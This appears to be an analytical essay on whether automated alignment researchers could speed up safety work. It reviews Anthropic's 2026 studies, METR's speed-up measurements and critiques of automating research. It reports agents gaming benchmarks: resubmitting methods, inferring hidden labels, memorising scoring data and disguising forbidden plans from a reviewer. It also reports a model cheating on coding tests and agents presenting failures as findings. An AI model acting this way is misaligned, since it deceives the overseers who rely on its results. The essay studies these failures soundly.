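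Outside researchers can do part of this work, such as trying interpretability methods on open models, whose weights and activations anyone can examine. Companies sometimes help by releasing their tools, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did with trained autoencoders for popular open models. But a result on an open model may not hold for a company's larger model, and only the company can check. Outsiders need permission to query the model to test an evaluation, access to its activations to do interpretability research, and a way to train it to work on training methods. Measuring how a safeguard affects real users requires access to their conversations, which companies have good reasons to keep private.

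Even with full access, an outside group would not decide whether the company uses its method. It couldn't postpone a release, assign engineers or accept slower answers in exchange for better protection. Even OpenAI's own Superalignment team, led by a co-founder, couldn't get the computing power it needed for its experiments.

Outsiders can sometimes avoid part of the problem by working inside a company temporarily. Anthropic's "Jacobian lens" reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its calculations. In the October *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) described an improved version that Ayonrinde had developed as an Anthropic fellow. It can replace the original without any other changes, so the company's researchers can start using it with little extra engineering. Employers interviewed by MATS also suggested giving fellows practice on large, shared codebases,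 which would prepare more of them for implementation jobs.

Funders can do something similar for an agenda they expect to expand by paying for engineers to reduce a method's running cost and for tests of whether it harms a model's other abilities. They can also ask an AI company early what result would persuade it to adopt the method, and which of its engineers would implement it. If nobody at the company can answer, adoption may take much longer than the four months in the earlier example, however quickly the research goes.

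## What automated alignment researchers have achieved

AI companies can move engineers and chips to a promising agenda quickly, but experienced researchers are scarce everywhere. An automated alignment researcher (AAR) is an AI agent that proposes, runs and analyses alignment experiments with little human help. AARs could ease the shortage because a company with one working AAR could run a hundred copies the same day, if it had the chips, without hiring or mentoring anyone.

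Anthropic published two large tests of automated alignment researchers, in April and August 2026. In both, the problem was outcome-gradable, meaning a computer can score success. For example, a computer can count how often a newly trained model lies on a fixed set of questions, but someone still has to decide whether those questions capture what people mean by honesty.

### Weak-to-strong supervision

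The April study addressed weak-to-strong supervision, a problem OpenAI's Superalignment team had worked on in 2023. A small model stands in for human supervisors and labels a set of examples, many of them incorrectly. Researchers then train a larger model on those labels. The larger model can do much better than the small model if it learns what the labels were meant to express, but merely imitating the small model would make it no better.

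Researchers measure success by the "performance gap recovered", or PGR:

PGR = (student's score − teacher's score) / (ceiling − teacher's score).

The ceiling is the score the student reaches when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that scores 65% after learning from the teacher has recovered 5 of the 20 points between the teacher's score and the ceiling, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.25. A PGR of 1 would mean the teacher's mistakes had not lowered the student's score.

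People had found this problem hard. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, observed that student models outperformed their teachers across 21 datasets, but most of its attempts to increase the effect failed.

### Nine agents and two researchers

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem to nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. The teacher was an open model with half a billion parameters, and the student had four billion. The student's main task was to judge which of two chatbot answers was better. Two of the human researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days. With the teacher and ceiling from the example above, the student would score 64.6% at the humans' PGR and 79.4% at the agents', against a ceiling of 80%. The agents' combined 800 hours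 of work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or $22 an hour.

The comparison favours the agents in several ways. The two researchers tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and started with the researchers' code. The agents also worked far more hours than the 112 that two people would work in a week at eight hours a day. The result is good evidence that agents can make rapid progress on a problem of this kind, but it doesn't show that an agent achieves more per hour than a researcher.

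Each agent worked on its own isolated computer and could post findings to a shared forum, read other agents' posts, and copy their code. Sharing worked best when every agent had a full local copy of the findings to browse. Agents that had to search a database by keyword missed results they didn't know to look for.

The researchers also gave each agent a different starting direction. In his newsletter *Import AI 454*, Anthropic co-founder Clark quotes their description of these directions as very short and ambiguous. According to Anthropic's summary of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), one agent was directed to use interpretability tools and another to give some training examples more weight than others. Nine agents without separate directions soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the student learn from its own predictions. They made slower progress and finished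 at almost three times the human score, or a little under 0.7. Economists' "stepping on toes" effect therefore applies to copies of a model too, and short directions from a person reduced it.

The agents performed worse when given more detailed instructions. Without prescribed steps, they ran small tests of an idea before committing to a full experiment. When the researchers prescribed a fixed sequence of steps, the agents skipped these tests and went straight from a plan to a full experiment. The agents also did much worse with a long list of specific ideas, which Claude had written in advance, than with vague directions. Wen and colleagues drew these lessons from development runs and did not test them at full scale.

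Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas may make up for a lack of research taste. That seems plausible for this problem. Each training run took less than two hours, so an agent could find out the same day whether an idea was any good. Trying many ideas would be a much weaker substitute for taste if each one took months to test.

### Whether the April methods worked elsewhere

The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. They exploited patterns in the data that revealed the right answers, kept the luckiest of many near-identical runs, and used repeated scoring to work out some of the hidden labels. None of the human researchers had predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers patched the environment. Limiting the number of scored attempts helped only when the limit was very strict. Anthropic reports that the team detected and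 disqualified the entries that used these tricks. Even entries without such tricks gain from repeated scoring, because the best of many noisy scores is usually partly luck.

Wen and colleagues therefore tested two of the agents' best methods on mathematics and code, which the agents had not used to develop them. The researchers could adjust the settings but not the methods. The better one reached 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human result for code. The other, which relied on the student's guesses before any training, reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, where those guesses were much poorer. These results are better evidence than the 0.97, though they all came from the same small teacher and student.

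The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems. The method compares the teacher's labels with the larger model's untrained predictions, estimates which labels are likely to be wrong, and corrects them before training. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. On Anthropic's production data, the larger model's untrained predictions were too weak to correct many labels. Wen and colleagues suspect they measured these predictions too crudely, since they tried only one way of eliciting them.

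The Decoder, a news site, reported in its headline that the results had "vanished in production". That is a fair description of the trial, but the trial was small. In its summary, Anthropic calls the tested method the agents' most effective, whereas the technical account identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. Wen and colleagues do not report a production trial of the method that scored 0.97. One method's failure is weak evidence about the others, but this trial was the test closest to actual adoption.

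### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a broader set of problems. Wen and Kirchner had also worked on the April study. The new agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, and each team tried to train one kind of bad behaviour out of a small open model with two to seven billion parameters.

| Alignment failure | What the model does | Share of the gap closed |
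|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | exploits a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | states something it knows is false when pressured | 82% |
| Prompt injection | obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | helps with a harmful request in disguise | 67% |
| Social bias | lets someone's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
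| Privacy violation | reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The gap is the difference between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. If training raises a model's score from 0.6 to 0.8 out of 1, the method has closed half the gap. Agents working on a failure had to improve three to five benchmarks at once, and their overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap closed on each. A method that closed 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks would score 43%, compared with an ordinary average of 63%. A method that left any benchmark unimproved would score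 zero.

Four agents began by writing a shared survey of published methods. Five AARs then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, posting their results to a forum and a leaderboard. In each round, an agent chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing any results, so it couldn't invent a justification later. A separate copy of Claude checked the code. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the model. It couldn't use test data or copy answers from Claude or any larger model, and the researchers rejected methods that caused a statistically clear loss in mathematics, general knowledge or instruction-following.

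Using several benchmarks turned out to be important. An appendix to Chen, Wen and Kirchner's earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, describes a team that optimised for a single prompt-injection benchmark. Its best method closed 71% of the gap on that test. The method closed only 2% on one related test and made the model worse on another (−12%), though it did well on a third. In a larger trial with jailbreaks, three teams each optimised for one benchmark, and their winning methods gave almost no average improvement on the other benchmarks.

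The methods developed on several benchmarks generalized better. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models between 1.8 and 4.7 times larger. That is encouraging, although the largest of these, at 14 billion parameters, was far smaller than a frontier model.

Chen and colleagues also tested the models with Petri, a tool in which one AI system tries to provoke bad behaviour in conversation and another grades the worst of it from 1 to 10 (most harmful). The methods helped on almost every failure, but by very different amounts. The average grade fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection but only from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception, although the methods for the two failures had closed similar shares of the benchmark gap. A method from the middle of the deception leaderboard did about as well on Petri as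 the winner, so the later rounds of optimisation may have improved the leaderboard score more than the model's honesty. This conclusion is tentative because the researchers audited only four methods for each of two failures.

All ten winning methods also made the model worse at following instructions, five of them by between 9.5 and 12 percentage points. The tests were too small to reject a method unless the loss exceeded roughly 11 to 13 points. The earlier version's abstract described the methods as preserving general capability, which the later version changed to "largely preserving". A company would probably not release a model that had become 10 points worse at following instructions, so someone would have to fix this before adopting one of these methods.

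In a separate experiment, twelve agents spent a week on each of two larger open models, with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, trying to reduce ten kinds of unsafe behaviour at once. Each agent had eight chips, so each run used about 16,000 chip-hours. The agents closed 22% and 39% of the gap on a combined measure, respectively. Some attempts scored much higher, but partly because the models refused harmless requests, which was the main reason the researchers rejected attempts. On the larger model, the agents found their best acceptable method 80 hours before the end, and none of their 112 later attempts beat it.

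### Cheating in the August study

Chen and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 review the records of all 1,601 runs. They found cheating in 39 of them, or 2.4%, and excluded these runs. Two thirds of the excluded runs involved resubmitting the same method in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Others imitated the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the winning methods came from a flagged run.

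The true rate may have been higher. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the review caught most of the cheating, because plans to cheat still tend to appear in Opus 4.8's written reasoning, but it says this might not be true of future models. Chen and colleagues also note that their agents were not trying very hard to avoid detection.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people who had at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and averaged 2.5 years. Each person had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to describe a training method, which the study's team then carried out. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures. For all seven, the agents found a method that did better than the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average.

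The agents were also much cheaper than the researchers, at about $4 an hour in model use compared with $150 an hour in pay. Five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost about $128, whereas one idea from a researcher cost up to $1,200. Neither figure includes the cost of the chips.

The main weakness of the comparison is that each researcher wrote a plan without seeing how it performed, while the agents could try about 150 methods for most failures and learn from every result. For three of the seven failures, no human idea that passed the capability checks scored above zero. A researcher who had seen that result might have fixed the problem in an afternoon.

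The agents' lead over humans on deception is much smaller when the best methods are compared instead of the averages. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the deception gap on average across several runs, compared with 20% for human ideas. But the best human idea closed 68%, and the best method in the agents' main run closed 82%. Both methods worked mainly by training the model to give the same answer under pressure as it gives when asked plainly. The agents' version added refinements, such as pairs of examples that differed only in whether a statement was true. The agents also relied on existing work for sycophancy, where 98% of their methods used one published technique. They mostly contributed by searching persistently for better versions of ideas that people already had.

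Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct comparison, and they accept that researchers at frontier companies might do better with more time and stronger incentives. They think the result supports a division of labour in which people build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

The two researchers in the April study did get to iterate, but only on four older methods. So neither study compared the agents with people who could both invent a method and improve it after seeing the results. The costs of using people and agents were closer in the April study than in the August one. At $150 an hour, 112 hours of the researchers' time would cost $16,800, compared with $18,000 for the agents, which got a far better result.

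### A trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8

Chen and colleagues tested whether such agents can help train an AI company's own models. They asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of Opus 4.8 that had received some alignment-related training but not most of Anthropic's usual programme. Sonnet 5 scores slightly below Opus 4.8 on a general index of capability, so a weaker model was training a stronger one, as might happen if each generation of AI helped to align the next.

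Sonnet 5 could create training examples but could not change the training method. It tested more than 50 sets of examples in about 60 hours. Training on the best set, which had about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap in Petri conversations covering the ten failures. The released version of Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, had closed 72%.

Anthropic describes the result as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure. That comparison is generous, because production training has to address much more than these ten failures. Sonnet 5 was also optimising for the same kind of audit that produced its final score. Nobody tested whether the gains would survive the further training a commercial model goes through, such as long periods of reinforcement learning on other tasks.

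Even so, this result is more encouraging for adoption than the April trial. The agent improved a near-frontier model in less than three days and avoided methods that made the model refuse more harmless requests or show more signs of recognising a test. Training examples are also fairly easy for a company to inspect and add to an existing process. Chen and colleagues present this as an early study and don't report that Anthropic used the examples in a released model.

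### Whether the agents needed human direction

Giving the agents different starting directions helped a great deal in April, but starting them from an experienced researcher's idea did not help in August. Chen and colleagues compared 30 runs that started from a human idea with 30 in which the agents chose their own starting point, and the two groups did about equally well. On jailbreaks, they also gave each of the five agents in a team a different human idea. These agents tried more varied methods at first, but within about 20 methods they had converged as much as the other teams, and they did no better in the end.

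The two groups of agents received different instructions, which makes their results easier to reconcile. The April agents received directions a few words long, meant mainly to keep them from pursuing the same approach. The August agents received complete proposals, which they had to carry out faithfully before trying anything else. Wen and colleagues had already found that detailed ideas worked worse than vague directions, although Claude had written the detailed ideas in their study.

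The August agents that chose for themselves also had plenty of human ideas to draw on, because they began by surveying the published research. The test shows that a person didn't need to choose the starting point, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether human ideas help. When they removed the survey from runs on sycophancy that had no internet access, the share of the gap closed fell from 29% to 21%. They compared only one run of each kind, so the drop may be partly chance.

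The problems differed too. Researchers have written a lot about jailbreaks and sycophancy, so an agent that settles early on the leading published method has probably chosen a good one. For weak-to-strong supervision, the best of the published methods that the two researchers tuned recovered only 23% of the gap, so the agents lost more by settling early. The August finding is also based on more runs, while the April comparison used one team of nine agents in each condition. Some of the April difference could be luck, but the agents' rapid convergence is a plausible cause.

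Clark described setting the directions as the only meaningful role people had in the April research, and wondered when AI systems could do that too. They apparently could for the August problems. But people also built the measures used in both studies, which Clark's description leaves out. Wen and colleagues put substantial effort into making their tests hard to game, removing patterns that gave away the answers. Chen and colleagues inspected roughly 25 examples and 25 model responses for each candidate benchmark before using it. They also decided which failures to study and what losses in capability to tolerate. The agents' hourly costs exclude this labour.

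Both problems could be graded by outcome only because people had done that work. Wen and colleagues accept that the main constraint therefore moves from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. Chen and colleagues note that a new or very rare failure may have no benchmark, which would leave the agents with nothing to optimise. They also expect progress to slow for failures that appear only during days of autonomous work, because each test would take much longer than their 30-minute training runs.

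### Replications and evidence from other groups

As of early December 2026, no group outside Anthropic appears to have published a full replication of either study, although both teams released their code. The closest earlier work, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), describes an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak with little human help. It came from the same Anthropic fellowship programme in March, so it isn't independent evidence.

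Agents doing other kinds of AI research have shown similar strengths and weaknesses. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), two frontier agents worked under identical conditions to build systems for processing recordings of Quran recitation. One kept its solution general even when that lowered its score, while the other did whatever reduced the measured error, including memorising the examples used for scoring. Once the researchers told the agents that the systems would also be tested on hidden data, the memorising stopped and most of the difference in scores disappeared. This supports the use of unseen tests in both Anthropic studies and suggests that the choice of agent matters more without such tests.

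*Beyond Final Scores* (2026), an evaluation of agents on long research projects, found that they could produce competitive solutions but not consistently, and that real innovation was rare. Inconsistency matters much less when a computer can score 150 attempts and keep the best one than when an experienced person has to read them all.

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, offers the most developed critique. It treats the April study as an example of an early stage of automation, in which people still choose the targets and interpret the results. The paper is mainly concerned with alignment research that cannot be scored, but two of its points also apply here. Agents trained to produce work that people approve of will tend to make the mistakes reviewers are least likely to notice, and agents with the same training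 will tend to share blind spots. In the August study, Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating, while another Claude model ran and graded the Petri conversations. The public benchmarks and strict separation of the test data gave some protection, but an outside team using a different company's model as the judge would provide more.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) contrasts most sharply with Anthropic's results. The researchers gave agents the central questions of two unpublished machine-learning papers, six days, $3,000 of model use and access to chips. The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8, the same model as Chen and colleagues' agents. The papers' original authors graded the agents' versions and rejected both, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1.

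The two agents did all the engineering and proposed hypotheses similar to the original authors'. But they tested these hypotheses on small or artificial datasets and presented the failures as substantial findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised the experimental design, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

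Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and had their own preferred approach to each question. Repeating one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol produced much the same result, so the outcome was not specific to Claude. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, which may do better. Opus 4.8, at least, seems to have done far better when it had a score to improve.

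*Aligning Autoresearch* (late October 2026) is the most direct test of whether agents could take over the job that people did in both Anthropic studies. It examined how people and agents create benchmarks together and found that people still had a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with the ideas. It also introduced a test of whether agents can find where someone has gamed a result, and current agents did not do this well enough. A team that handed an agenda to AARs would still need people to decide what to measure and to check that high scores were earned honestly.

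## How much automation shortens the whole delay

Anthropic's two studies automated much of the research on problems that a computer could score. In the earlier 24-month example, research takes 6 months, so even if agents finished it instantly, the other three stages would still take 18 months.

### The delay stage by stage

The table shows the effect of making one stage after another ten times faster. The last column gives the chance that the methods are ready in time, assuming, as before, that the promising result comes in year 2 and dangerous AI is five years away on average.

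| What becomes ten times faster | Funding | Staffing | Research | Adoption | Total months | Chance in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 24 | 0.45 |
| research | 6 | 8 | 0.6 | 4 | 18.6 | 0.49 |
| research and staffing | 6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4 | 11.4 | 0.55 |
| research, staffing and funding | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 4 | 6 | 0.61 |
| all four stages | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.64 |

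Faster research saves 5.4 months, less than a quarter of the total delay. Staffing is the longest stage, so the same improvement there saves 7.2 months. After both improvements, funding and adoption take up 10 of the remaining 11.4 months, so further gains in research would hardly shorten the delay.

Making the whole process ten times faster would cut it from 24 months to 2.4. Even if staffing and research took no time, funding and adoption would have to shrink from 10 months to 2.4, and the quickest cases so far add up to more than that. Coefficient Giving approved the money for Jacob Tsimerman's institute in 12 days, and Anthropic took three and a half months to go from publishing its Constitutional Classifiers to using them. An agenda that matched both, with staffing and research ten times faster, would take 5.3 months, which is about four and a half times faster overall.

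AI could do some of the work in these two stages. An agent can summarise an applicant's earlier papers and check a budget in minutes. But applicants spend much of the six months waiting for a round to open or for someone to read the proposal. A funder can shorten that wait without AI, as Coefficient Giving did when it removed approvals. Agents can also do much of the engineering that adoption requires, but someone at the company still has to decide that the protection is worth the expense.

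Agents might also produce the promising result sooner, a benefit the table leaves out. If the result came after one year instead of two and the delay were still 2.4 months, the chance of being in time would rise from 0.64 to 0.79.

### Measurements of the speed-up

The factor of ten is an assumption, and controlled experiments have found much smaller gains. In early 2025 METR let experienced software developers choose their own tasks, then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time by an estimated 18% for the ten developers who had taken part before and 4% for the newcomers, but both estimates were consistent with no effect.

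METR thinks the second experiment probably understates the gain. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided any task that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably added to the reluctance.

People's own estimates are higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, and the median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. The two answers can differ because people use AI for jobs that weren't worth doing before, such as making an attractive display of their data. The estimate of value is the better guide to research progress. METR's staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew developers in the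 first experiment had overestimated AI's effect by about 40 percentage points.

Records of work with coding agents have a similar weakness. METR (2026) estimated that seven of its technical staff finished the tasks they gave to agents 1.5 to 13 times as fast as they would have without them. METR treats these figures as a soft upper limit on the real productivity gain because people choose tasks that agents do well.

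METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave every participant AI, which avoids the problem of people refusing to work without it. Participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This pilot measured the gain from changing models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger. But participants could measure their progress by timing the script, and they might have gained less on a vaguer problem.

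Making research 1.4 times as fast would cut the 24-month delay to 22.3 months, and making it three times as fast would cut it to 20. The total delay therefore depends less on exactly how much AI speeds up research than on whether it also speeds up staffing.

### Faster research inside the AI companies

The largest estimates come from inside the AI companies. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Their estimate of the pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on how they analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when they included other companies' models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at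 Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a doubling of overall progress implies a much bigger gain for each researcher. Models improve through larger training runs as well as better methods. If AI doubled the overall pace through better methods alone, those methods must be improving two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, progress rises with the square root of labour, so AI must have multiplied effective labour by between four and nine. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, which raises Cotra's estimate to about tenfold. Anthropic's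 staff have informally reported gains of about twelvefold.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks this gives AI too much of the credit. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power for testing ideas. Counting that extra computing power reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, who has modelled the effect of AI on AI research, in which progress is proportional to

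(labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45.

By the same formula, a safety team needs more computing power as well as more agents. Ten times the labour with the same computing power would make research about 3.5 times as fast, cutting the six-month research stage to 1.7 months. A tenfold speed-up would take about 66 times the labour, or ten times both the labour and the computing power. These exponents describe work on AI capabilities, which often needs large experiments. For safety work with short, small training runs, like those in Anthropic's August study, labour probably matters more and computing power less.

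OpenAI aimed to build an automated research intern, a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, by September 2026. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that the company met this goal by its own measurements. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day worked by a person in the research organisation. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up very little of what the agents wrote.

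OpenAI's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Fortune (2026) describes this as a system that could set its own research questions, a job people still do at OpenAI.

### The case that automation changes the answer

Agents could help most with staffing, because nobody has to train or mentor a new copy. A seed team with one experienced leader could therefore expand without taking mentors from other agendas. Wen and colleagues suggest that thousands of agents working in parallel could in principle compress months of human research into hours.

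Agents also let a funder turn money into research without hiring anyone. At the April study's cost of $22 an hour, the $40m expansion grant in the earlier example would buy about 1.8 million agent-hours, roughly what 900 people work in a year. An agent's hour is worth less than an experienced researcher's on many problems, but a funder with plenty of money and few people to hire could accept less research per dollar. Cook and Corlouer assumed that doubling a year's spending would yield only 1.23 times as much research, which may be too pessimistic once funders can spend on agents.

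Automation would give senior researchers more time for harder questions. Wen and colleagues point out that time spent on well-specified problems is taken from vaguer, riskier ideas, which most need human judgement. OpenAI reports a small saving of this kind. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong, but attendance fell in 2026 as people took these problems to agents, and one team stopped holding the sessions.

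Automation could also speed up the training of mentors. In the earlier growth model, each senior researcher supervises three juniors, and the number of seniors doubles in 3.9 years. If agents answered enough routine questions that each senior could supervise six juniors equally well, the number of seniors would double in 2.2 years.

The gains may also keep growing. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no clear bottleneck to further speedups in Anthropic's research. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have reached its present speed by hiring any number of people. If agents sped up safety research in the same way, they would speed it up more than fellowship programmes could by training more researchers.

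### Errors that nobody notices

Faster research is useful only if it is correct. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem, where experts can agree on whether the answer is correct, from fuzzy tasks, where they may not. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge, such as deciding whether a picture contains a bus. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when human judgement is wrong in a consistent direction, because people will then approve bad work and train agents to produce more of it.

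Alignment research has many such tasks because researchers can't directly measure what they care about. They can't safely give a powerful model the chance to do serious harm, so they have to study substitutes, such as honesty tests or weaker models, and judge what the results imply. Capabilities researchers usually have it easier because they can directly test the skill they want to improve, such as mathematics.

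Human researchers make mistakes of judgement too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. But in alignment, a company might discover its mistake only after deploying a dangerous model, so Bowkis and colleagues argue that researchers can't count on correcting errors as they go.

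They also expect agents' errors to be harder to spot than people's. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model taking it, which few human researchers would do. Agents can also produce so much work that reviewers have to hurry, and human reviewers may be unable to assess some arguments about systems more capable than people. These problems can arise without deliberate sabotage, though current models do sometimes cheat. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time when given impossible coding tasks.

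Even correct papers can mislead reviewers who wrongly treat them as independent evidence. Suppose reviewers initially think there is a 20% chance that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals. Ten papers then each report a result that is twice as likely if the model isn't doing so. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 1 in 4,000. If they all depend on one shared assumption and together provide no more evidence than one paper, the chance is still 11%. Agents' shared blind spots make this mistake more likely.

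Chen and colleagues, who ran Anthropic's August study, cite this argument and say their own research problems are safer to automate because a benchmark decides whether a fix works. Using a benchmark answers the worry about fallible reviewers but not the worry about substitutes. In their discussion of limitations, they accept that their benchmarks are only rough stand-ins for how a deployed model behaves.

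A better reply is that many safety methods, such as monitors designed to catch sabotage, are useful without anyone judging whether a model is safe overall. If agents improve such a monitor, a company gets a better safeguard even if it doesn't know whether the model would try to cause harm. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is strongest against using agents to decide that a much more capable system is trustworthy.

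Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to make agents reliable on hard-to-judge tasks. Developers could train them on similar tasks that people can judge and hope that the skill transfers, or break a hard judgement into easier ones. But nobody can directly check whether the skill has transferred to a task that nobody can score, and some of the smaller judgements will still be hard. Wen and colleagues are more optimistic, and think a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let agents work on problems that no computer can score. Somebody would first have to establish that the solution was general, which is also a difficult judgement.

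### Who checks the results

For most failures in Anthropic's August study, the agents wrote about 150 short papers, one for each method. A person who spent half an hour on each would need 75 hours, nearly two working weeks, to read what the agents wrote in two days. Chen and colleagues could avoid most of this reading because they could use the scores to find the best methods. Without scores, checking the papers could easily take longer than the research did.

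Suppose human judgement takes up two of the six months of research in the example. If agents do the rest ten times faster, the stage falls to 2.4 months, and no number of agents can bring it below two. If the extra results also double the judgement needed, the stage takes 4.4 months, and the saving shrinks from 3.6 months to 1.6.

Agents aren't ready to take over this judgement. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. In research, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which is a serious fault in a reviewer.

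The models are improving quickly, however. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leading models averaged 65% in the October round of the test. In November, Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, though GPT-6.2 Astra was still at 65%. A model that averages 82% saves a lot of work, but somebody still has to find what it got wrong or left out.

The people who can do this are mostly senior researchers, and every agenda is already short of them. Employers told MATS in interviews that AI tools help senior engineers most. A likely reason is that experienced engineers can quickly see when an agent has solved the wrong problem.

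Two points partly answer this, though neither helps much with research taste. First, an agent that saves a senior researcher 20 hours a week but creates 10 hours of checking still saves 10 hours overall. Second, seniority may matter less than familiarity with the tools. In METR's survey, people who had used AI tools for longer reported larger gains, and a junior researcher can get that experience in months.

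### Whether safety research gains on capabilities research

AI companies use the same agents to make their models more capable, so automation may also bring dangerous AI closer. In the earlier formula, the chance of being in time depends only on the ratio of the wait for working methods to the average wait for dangerous AI. If automation halves the average wait for dangerous AI, it has to cut the wait for working methods by more than half to improve that chance.

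| Wait for a promising result, then scale-up delay | Dangerous AI in 5 years on average | In 2.5 years on average |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years, then 24 months | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 2 years, then 11.4 months | 0.55 | 0.31 |
| 2 years, then 2.4 months | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 1 year, then 11.4 months | 0.68 | 0.46 |

If dangerous AI is twice as close, cutting the expansion delay tenfold still leaves the chance below the original 0.45, because the early work still takes two years. Getting the promising result in one year and expanding it in 11.4 months just restores the original chance. Faster expansion is still worth having in the second column, where the chance without it is 0.20.

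Halving the wait may overstate the effect of automation. Agents don't build data centres, and a company whose research speeds up still has to wait for chips. A five-year forecast may also already include the expected speed-up, in which case halving it would count the speed-up twice. On the other hand, Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound, which would bring dangerous AI even sooner.

Capabilities researchers seem likely to gain more from agents at first, because their targets are easier to score and AI companies give them far more computing power. OpenAI says it can't assume that safety and alignment will keep pace. Safety researchers have one advantage, since many of their experiments are small enough that ideas and labour limit them more than chips do. AI companies could also change how the gains divide by giving safety a larger share of their agents' time.

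Anthropic is trying a modest version of this. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November 2026 that the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Safety researchers can presumably use the model during those two weeks. If a better model came out every three months, they would have sole use of the best one about 15% of the time.

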